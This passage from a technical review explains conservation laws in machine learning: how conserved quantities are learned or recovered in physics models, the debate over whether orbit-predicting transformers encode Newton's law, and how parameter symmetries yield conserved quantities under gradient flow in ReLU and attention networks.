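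This is consistent with the results on water, because a model without exact conservation can predict unseen trajectories accurately and still have a small systematic error that ruins a long simulation. The value of building in conservation therefore depends on how long the model has to run without correction.

### Finding conserved quantities

A system's trajectories can indicate how many quantities it conserves, even when nobody knows what those quantities are. The state of a planet moving in a plane has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. If the orbit closes, the planet's states form a one-dimensional curve because three quantities are conserved, namely the energy, the angular momentum and the direction of the ellipse's long axis. If the ellipse slowly turns, only the energy and angular momentum are conserved, and the states fill a two-dimensional surface. In *Machine Learning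 Conservation Laws from Trajectories* (2021), Liu and Tegmark count conserved quantities by estimating the dimension of the region that a trajectory fills.

With an equation of motion or a trained network that predicts rates of change, one can solve for the quantities themselves. If the state s changes at the rate v(s), a function C is conserved when

∇C(s) · v(s) = 0

This is the condition for invariance under a generator, with the motion itself as the transformation. For a mass on a spring, dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −x. Trying C = ax² + bxp + cp² gives

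2(a − c)xp + b(p² − x²) = 0

so b = 0 and a = c, and the method finds x² + p², which is twice the energy. If friction changes the second equation to dp/dt = −x − 0.1p, the only solution is a = b = c = 0. A program that always returns the most nearly constant candidate would still report something close to x² + p², so it needs a test on a system with friction. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) includes a control of this kind.

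### Can a model predict orbits without Newton's law?

A network might also learn physical laws just by learning to predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. They encoded each coordinate as a token representing one of 7,000 bins. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

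To see whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law of gravitation is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the sizes of the forces in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

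Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules that don't carry over to new tasks. Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the training setup, in which neighbouring coordinate bins start with unrelated vectors, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. In the released model, a linear map from the learned vectors to the true coordinates reached an R² of only 0.86. The model's accurate predictions suggest that later layers make up for much of this, so poor input vectors can't be the whole explanation.

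The second part of the reply is more informative. Liu and colleagues trained smaller experiments on continuous coordinates, adding noise to past positions so that the model learned to correct its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the model could see. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

x_next ≈ 2x_now − x_before + (F/m)Δt²

A model given only two positions needs something like the force to predict the next one. With two positions, a linear probe on the activations recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, that R² fell to about 0.9, but the probe now recovered the shape and direction of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998.

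Liu and colleagues call the short-context model Newtonian and the long-context model Keplerian, after the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses. For a planet of unit mass, the energy is −GM/2a and the squared angular momentum is GMb²/a, where a and b are half the ellipse's length and width, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. All the orbits in this dataset have GM = 1, so the ellipse's dimensions determine both of these conserved quantities. The short-context model encoded the force that keeps them constant. The long-context model encoded the quantities themselves most precisely, and it also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would do better in unfamiliar situations.

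### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original transformer had encoded the force and that fine-tuning destroyed the evidence. They repeated the orbit experiment but froze the model's weights and trained only a linear probe on its activations. On solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model's own predictions. All the fine-tuning data came from systems with the same solar mass, and the neurons that changed most tracked speed and distance less closely than before.

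Failure after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the information was missing. But this result doesn't show that the model had learned Newton's law, because the probe's average error was still 24.5 per cent, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted adds a 1/r² term to a remainder, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses. The complaint about narrow data also applies more clearly to the test on our own solar system than to the five strange formulas, which came from fine-tuning on 10,000 systems.

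The two sides are partly asking different questions. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model uses Newtonian mechanics when it learns a new task, and argued that a probe can't show which of the many readable quantities a model uses. Their negative result on that question still holds for the model and fine-tuning method they tested. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), a perspective from July, goes further, taking the orbit study as evidence that models often fail to internalise real mechanisms. That conclusion is too strong for orbits, because modest changes to the inputs and the context in the two replies produced models with a precise internal encoding of the force.

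### Does the model use the energy it encodes?

A planet's position and velocity determine how it moves next, and its energy stays constant as a consequence. A network that predicts the next state could conserve energy in the same way, without computing it as a step in the prediction, even if a probe can read the energy from its activations.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested this on a network trained to predict a pendulum's next state. A linear probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00. They then moved the activations along the probe's direction until the probe's output matched the energy of a different state, and ran the rest of the network. The change in the prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy. When they trained a new output on the same activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on the energy, the same intervention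 gave a correlation of 0.97.

They conclude that the training objective decides whether a network uses a conserved quantity. The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because it describes a new output trained for a task that needs the energy, not the original network. The edited activations are also artificial. A pendulum's angle and velocity fix its energy, so no real state has one state's angle and velocity and another's energy. Still, the first result is a useful warning against treating a successful probe as evidence of use. It also held for Poseidon-B, a fluid model with 158 million weights. A probe recovered the kinetic energy of the flow with an R² of 0.92, but changing it had almost no effect on the model's predictions. (Viscosity slowly drains this energy, so it is only approximately constant.)

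Sometimes the energy is hard to recover from a network. For waves described by 32 numbers, a probe on the next-state network recovered it with an R² of 0.13, compared with 0.99 for a network trained on a target that depends on the energy. Probes can also give false positives. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* reports that four of six untrained networks passed the threshold that the researchers had previously used as evidence of a learned quantity.

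That study therefore recovers a constraint from a trained model's internal state and corrects violations of it, to test whether they contribute to the error when the model predicts many steps ahead. The correction improved these predictions, so in this case reading out a conserved quantity also gave a way to repair the model.

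## Do symmetries of the weights produce conserved quantities in training?

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving its weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With infinitely small steps, this becomes gradient flow, where each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. As the first section mentioned, training the model abx by gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, because multiplying a by a nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the model unchanged.

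To derive this, take one example with input x and target y, and let the loss be ½(abx − y)². Write r = abx − y for the error. The weights then follow

da/dt = −rxb,  db/dt = −rxa

and so

d/dt (a² − b²) = 2a(−rxb) − 2b(−rxa) = 0

With more examples, each adds terms of the same form, and these cancel too. Start from a = 2 and b = 1, with x = y = 1. The weights slide along the hyperbola a² − b² = 3 until ab = 1, which happens at about a = 1.82 and b = 0.55. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, work through this model and find that a² − b² is essentially the only quantity that stays constant for every dataset. (The weights also never leave the branch of the hyperbola on which they start.)

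Real training takes finite steps, which change the quantity a² − b². At a = 2 and b = 1, the slopes are 1 for a and 2 for b, so a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 1.9 and 0.8. The quantity falls from 3 to 3.61 − 0.64 = 2.97. In general, a step of size η multiplies it by 1 − (ηrx)², which is 0.99 here. Ten times as many steps of a tenth of the size would reduce it by about a tenth as much, and it stops changing once the model fits the data.

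Weight decay has a larger effect. It pulls every weight towards zero at a rate λ times its value, which adds −λa and −λb to the two equations. The result is

d/dt (a² − b²) = −2λ(a² − b²)

so the quantity shrinks by the factor e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.1, it falls from 3 to 0.41 by time 10. This decay doesn't depend on the data, so e^(2λt)(a² − b²) stays constant instead. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that every conserved quantity of gradient flow has a version like this under weight decay.

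### Three kinds of symmetry in a real network

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, generalise the example. Let θ be the list of all weights and v(θ) the direction in which a continuous symmetry moves them. The loss doesn't change along v, so its gradient is perpendicular to v, and gradient flow never moves the weights in that direction. If one further condition holds, the inner product θ · v(θ) stays constant. For the model abx, v is (a, −b), and the inner product is a² − b². Three kinds of symmetry that are common in networks meet the condition:

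| Change that leaves the loss alone | Where it occurs | Constant under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number to a set of weights | Weights from one input to all the logits of a softmax | Their sum |
| Multiply a set of weights by c | Weights just before batch normalisation | Their squared length |
| Multiply one set by c and divide another by c | Weights into and out of a ReLU unit | Difference of the squared lengths |

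(Batch normalisation shifts and rescales a unit's input to mean zero and standard deviation one over a batch of examples, so the size of the incoming weights has no effect.)

Training on random batches doesn't break these laws by itself, because the loss on each batch has the same symmetries. Finite steps do break two of them. They leave the sum alone, since the gradient's entries for those weights always add up to zero. But they lengthen a weight vector w that feeds into batch normalisation, because each step is at right angles to w. By Pythagoras,

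|w − ηg|² = |w|² + η²|g|²

where g is the gradient. Weight decay pulls the vector back in. Once the two effects balance, w keeps its length and turns by about √(2λη) radians per step, if we ignore the noise from random batches. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, that is a quarter of a degree per step, whatever the dataset. For a ReLU unit, finite steps can push the difference of squared lengths either way, depending on which set of weights has the larger gradient.

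Kunin and colleagues checked these formulas on VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, over 100 passes through a dataset of small photographs. Individual weights moved erratically, but the combinations in the table followed smooth curves that matched the predictions almost perfectly. Only the curves for the sums were forecasts, because they depend only on the starting value and the weight decay. The other two formulas need the sizes of the gradients recorded during training. The theory covers 12,751 combinations in the version with batch normalisation, a small number for a network with millions of weights.

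How long the laws hold approximately depends on the step size. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, if the gradients stay bounded, the expected drift after k steps of size η is at most a constant times η²k. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) trained a small language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps without weight decay. In each attention layer, they tracked the differences that should stay constant and, as a control, the corresponding sums, which need not. For the query and key matrices, the differences drifted much less than the sums. For the value and output matrices, the same was true in four of the six layers, but in the other two it held only for the first 5,000 steps.

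That experiment used plain gradient descent on random batches, but language models usually train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. In a simplified version of Adam, every weight moves at the same speed, and the sign of its slope sets the direction. Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically for conserved quantities under this rule and found none for two-layer linear networks or attention layers. The one exception was the model abx, where |a| − |b| stays constant. From a = 2 and b = 1, a step of 0.1 leads to 1.9 and 0.9, so |a| − |b| is still 1, but a² − b² has dropped from 3 to 2.8. Conserved quantities therefore depend on both the network and its training rule, and we shouldn't expect the laws of gradient flow to hold in a model trained with Adam.

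### Why this is only an analogy with Noether's theorem

Kunin and colleagues describe their result as strikingly similar to Noether's theorem, and both derive a conserved quantity from a symmetry. But Noether's theorem applies to motion derived from an action, and Nguyen and Montúfar point out that gradient flow isn't derived from one. In mechanics, the slope of the potential energy determines a particle's acceleration, so a moving particle keeps moving where the slope is zero. In gradient flow, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight determines the weight's velocity, so the weight stops changing when that slope is zero.

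The same symmetry can therefore have different consequences. A ball rolling without friction in a round bowl keeps its angular momentum and can circle forever. Two weights whose loss has the same shape move straight to the bottom during training. They have no angular momentum, but their direction from the centre stays constant.

Gradient flow has no action, so some researchers have treated it as the limit of a system that has one, in which the weights have a mass that shrinks to zero. According to Nguyen and Montúfar, Tanaka and Kunin found that some symmetries of the loss are not symmetries of such an action.

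### Four symmetries and three conserved quantities

In September 2026, Nguyen and Montúfar worked out the exact relation between the symmetries and the conserved quantities of gradient flow. The direction from conserved quantities to symmetries is straightforward. If a function h of the weights stays constant for every dataset and starting point, its gradient ∇h must be perpendicular to every possible gradient of the loss, so moving the weights along ∇h leaves the loss unchanged on every dataset. Every independent conserved quantity therefore comes with an independent symmetry of the loss. For most common loss functions, this symmetry also leaves the network's function unchanged, which makes it a parameter symmetry in the strict sense. The survey by Zhao and colleagues had listed as an open question whether all conserved quantities come from known symmetries.

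The reverse can fail. A symmetry gives a direction v(θ), but a conserved quantity needs a function h whose gradient is v. Such a function exists near a given setting of the weights only if the cross-derivatives match:

∂vᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂vⱼ/∂θᵢ for all i and j

The direction (a, −b) passes the test because both cross-derivatives are zero, and it is the gradient of ½(a² − b²). The rotation (−b, a) fails because its cross-derivatives are −1 and 1. This is the same field that, as a force, added energy to a particle on every lap.

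This condition also gives conserved quantities in some cases where the inner product θ · v is not conserved. For example, adding s to w₂ and multiplying w₁ by e^(−2s) leaves the model w₁e^(2w₂)x unchanged. The direction of this symmetry is (−2w₁, 1), which is the gradient of w₂ − w₁², so w₂ − w₁² stays constant under gradient flow, although θ · v does not.

The smallest network with a gap is y = UVᵀx, where U and V are 2 × 2 matrices. For any invertible matrix S, replacing U by US and V by V(S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product UVᵀ unchanged. Since S has four entries, there are four independent symmetries. With u₁ and u₂ as the columns of U, and v₁ and v₂ as the columns of V, they compare with the conserved quantities as follows:

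| Symmetry | Conserved quantity |
|---|---|
| Stretch u₁ and shrink v₁ | \|u₁\|² − \|v₁\|² |
| Stretch u₂ and shrink v₂ | \|u₂\|² − \|v₂\|² |
| Mix the columns with a symmetric matrix | u₁ · u₂ − v₁ · v₂ |
| Mix the columns with a rotation | None |

For the rotation, the inner product θ · v is zero at every setting of the weights, so it is constant but contains no information. The rotation also fails the cross-derivative test, but that alone doesn't rule out a fourth law, because a direction that fails can pass once it is multiplied by a suitable function. In the round bowl, for example, (−b, a) is not a gradient, but (−b, a)/(a² + b²) is the gradient of the angle, which stays constant.

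In the 2 × 2 network no such trick works, because training itself can rotate the columns. Start with U and V both equal to the identity, and train in four short bursts on different data:

1. Stretch both matrices by about 10 per cent along one axis, and shrink them by about as much along the other.
2. Do the same along the two diagonals.
3. Undo the first stretch.
4. Undo the second stretch.

Stretches in different directions don't commute, so the weights don't return to where they began. The product UVᵀ returns to within half a per cent of the identity, but U and V have both rotated by a little over one degree. The three conserved quantities are zero throughout. A fourth quantity that depended on this rotation would have changed, so it can't be conserved for every dataset. Similarly, a car can't move directly sideways, but it can reach a parking space beside it by combining turns with forward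 and backward movements.

In the general theorem, the number of conserved quantities is the number of weights minus the number of independent directions in which training can move them. The 2 × 2 network has eight weights. At any moment, the possible gradients span four directions, one for each entry of UVᵀ, and the other four are the symmetries. Combining bursts of training can also move the weights in a fifth direction, which leaves three conserved quantities. The number of symmetries equals the number of conserved quantities only if such combinations add no directions beyond those the gradients already span.

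### Which networks have complete lists

A list of conserved quantities is complete if every other conserved quantity is locally a function of those on the list. Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2023 that the known lists for two-layer linear and ReLU networks were complete. In 2025 they extended this work to convolutional ReLU blocks, single-head attention and the final softmax layer, and showed that a residual connection around a block doesn't change the block's conserved quantities. Tran and colleagues then covered newer activation functions and multi-head attention.

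| Component | Complete list under gradient flow |
|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU network | One difference of squared lengths per hidden unit |
| The same with GELU or SiLU | None |
| SwiGLU | One difference of squared lengths per hidden unit |
| Softmax classification layer | One sum per input |
| Attention, for each head | The entries of QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO |

Here Q, K, V and O are a head's query, key, value and output matrices, with one column for each of the head's internal coordinates. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so a factor can move from the weights before it to the weights after it. GELU and SiLU, which are smooth alternatives to the ReLU, don't have this property, so switching to them removes every law from the block. Swapping two hidden units still leaves the network's function unchanged, but a swap has no generator and gives no conserved quantity. SwiGLU, which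 many language models use, multiplies a SiLU output by a second, linear output. A factor can move between the linear part and the outgoing weights, which restores one law per unit.

Nguyen and Montúfar found a gap in Tran and colleagues' proof for several attention heads. Tran and colleagues had derived the right equations but had not shown that every solution is a function of the listed quantities. Nguyen and Montúfar's proof fills this gap and also covers grouped-query attention, where several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix.

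An attention head with 64 internal coordinates has 2 × 64² = 8,192 independent symmetries but only 4,160 conserved quantities, because the rotations among those symmetries don't produce any. If the model's token vectors have 768 entries, the head has 196,608 weights, so the conserved quantities fix about 2 per cent of its degrees of freedom.

Complete lists of conservation laws are rarer for whole deep networks. For a simplified transformer without normalisation, Marcotte and colleagues show that the laws involving only one block's weights are the same as if the block stood alone. Laws that combine several blocks could still exist, but a numerical search found none in a two-block residual network, except when every layer had width one. Nguyen and Montúfar obtained a complete list for deep networks whose activation functions are powers such as z², the first they know of for a deep architecture.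 For deep linear networks, they have only an upper limit on the number of laws.

### A record of where training began

Under gradient flow, a conserved quantity keeps its initial value throughout training, so the final weights contain partial information about the initial ones. For example, LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to a model's weights, and usually starts with one of them at zero. Under gradient flow, one could then recover all the initial inner products between the rows of the other matrix from the trained matrices alone. Weight decay gradually removes this information, and Adam distorts it.

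Conserved quantities help explain which of many possible solutions training reaches. For example, the model u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ perfectly fits a single training example with input (1, 1) and target 1 whenever the products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ add up to 1. If training starts with v₁ = v₂ = 0, u₁ = √3 and u₂ = 1, the conserved differences u² − v² are 3 and 1. Both pairs respond to the same error, so the two products grow in the ratio 3 to 1 and end at ¾ and ¼. The trained model then predicts 0.75 for the new input (1, 0). If u₁ and u₂ had started equal, it would predict 0.5. The initial function is zero in both cases, so the difference can't be predicted from that function alone.

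Even when the data completely determine the function, the conserved quantities influence which weights compute it. Nguyen and Montúfar analyse the 2 × 2 network learning to multiply its input by a fixed number. If that number is 1, and |u₁|² − |v₁|² starts at 3 while |u₂|² − |v₂|² and u₁ · u₂ − v₁ · v₂ start at 0, then U ends up stretching one direction by 1.82 and leaving the perpendicular direction unchanged, while V shrinks one direction by the same factor and leaves its perpendicular unchanged. The conservation laws fix these stretching factors but not the orientation of the matrices, because no conservation law governs the rotation.

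Unequal weights can also make training less stable. In the model abx with x = y = 1, the largest curvature of the loss at a solution is a² + b². This is 2 for the balanced solution a = b = 1 and 3.61 for the solution with a² − b² = 3. Gradient descent is unstable near a solution when the step size exceeds 2 divided by this curvature, so the step size limit is 1 for the balanced solution and 0.55 for the other. Marcotte and colleagues mention training methods that try to speed up training by resetting the conserved quantities, for example to zero.

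### Nothing about rotated inputs

Conserved quantities of this kind don't reveal whether a model gives a rotated image the same output as the original. The conservation laws hold for every dataset, so a network has the same ones whether it learns to output the sum of the pixels, which is rotation-invariant, or only the top-left pixel. Training never changes the values of these quantities, so the values can't reflect anything the network learned either.

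A particular dataset can add further conservation laws, and these may be related to input symmetries. When the linear model of the four-pixel image trains only on uniform grey images, all four weights always receive the same gradient, so the differences between them stay constant. If the weights start at (1, 0, 0, 0) and the target is the pixel sum, they end at (1.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). The model's departure from quarter-turn invariance is therefore conserved, so training never removes it. This law comes from the data, not from a parameter symmetry, and it disappears once the training set includes varied images. Nguyen and Montúfar cite a 2026 study by Galley and colleagues on laws that arise from symmetries of the data.

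### Many settings of the weights, one function

Parameter symmetry also limits what we can conclude from inspecting weights. The model abx computes 6x both when (a, b) is (2, 3) and when it is (600, 0.01), even though a is much larger in the second network. Sensitivity to a weight can be just as misleading. Adding 0.1 to a changes the output by 0.3x in the first network and by 0.001x in the second, although changing a by 10 per cent has the same effect in both. Activations have the same problem, because the hidden value ax is 300 times larger in the second network.

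Individual query coordinates have no fixed meaning either, because a change to K can undo any invertible matrix S applied to Q. Rotary position encodings, which most current language models use, reduce this freedom. They rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on a token's position, and S must commute with these rotations. This gives each pair a fixed meaning, but not the individual coordinates within it.

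A reading that depends on the weight setting therefore needs justification. There are two ways to provide it, and the safer is to use quantities that no parameter symmetry changes. For attention without position encodings, Nguyen and Montúfar prove that, near typical weight settings, the multiplications by invertible matrices are the only continuous changes that preserve the layer's function. The products QKᵀ and VOᵀ are therefore determined by that function, at least for a single layer. This supports the analysis of the point-cloud transformer, which used QKᵀ.

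The other way is to argue that training singles out a particular setting. For example, weight decay drives the conserved differences of a ReLU network towards zero, so the weights into and out of each hidden unit end up with equal lengths. Once they are equal, the length of the incoming weights does measure how strongly the unit can influence the output. In attention, weight decay removes the arbitrary stretches but leaves the rotations, so individual query coordinates would still need another justification. Anyone who relies on such an argument can easily check it by computing the differences from the trained weights.
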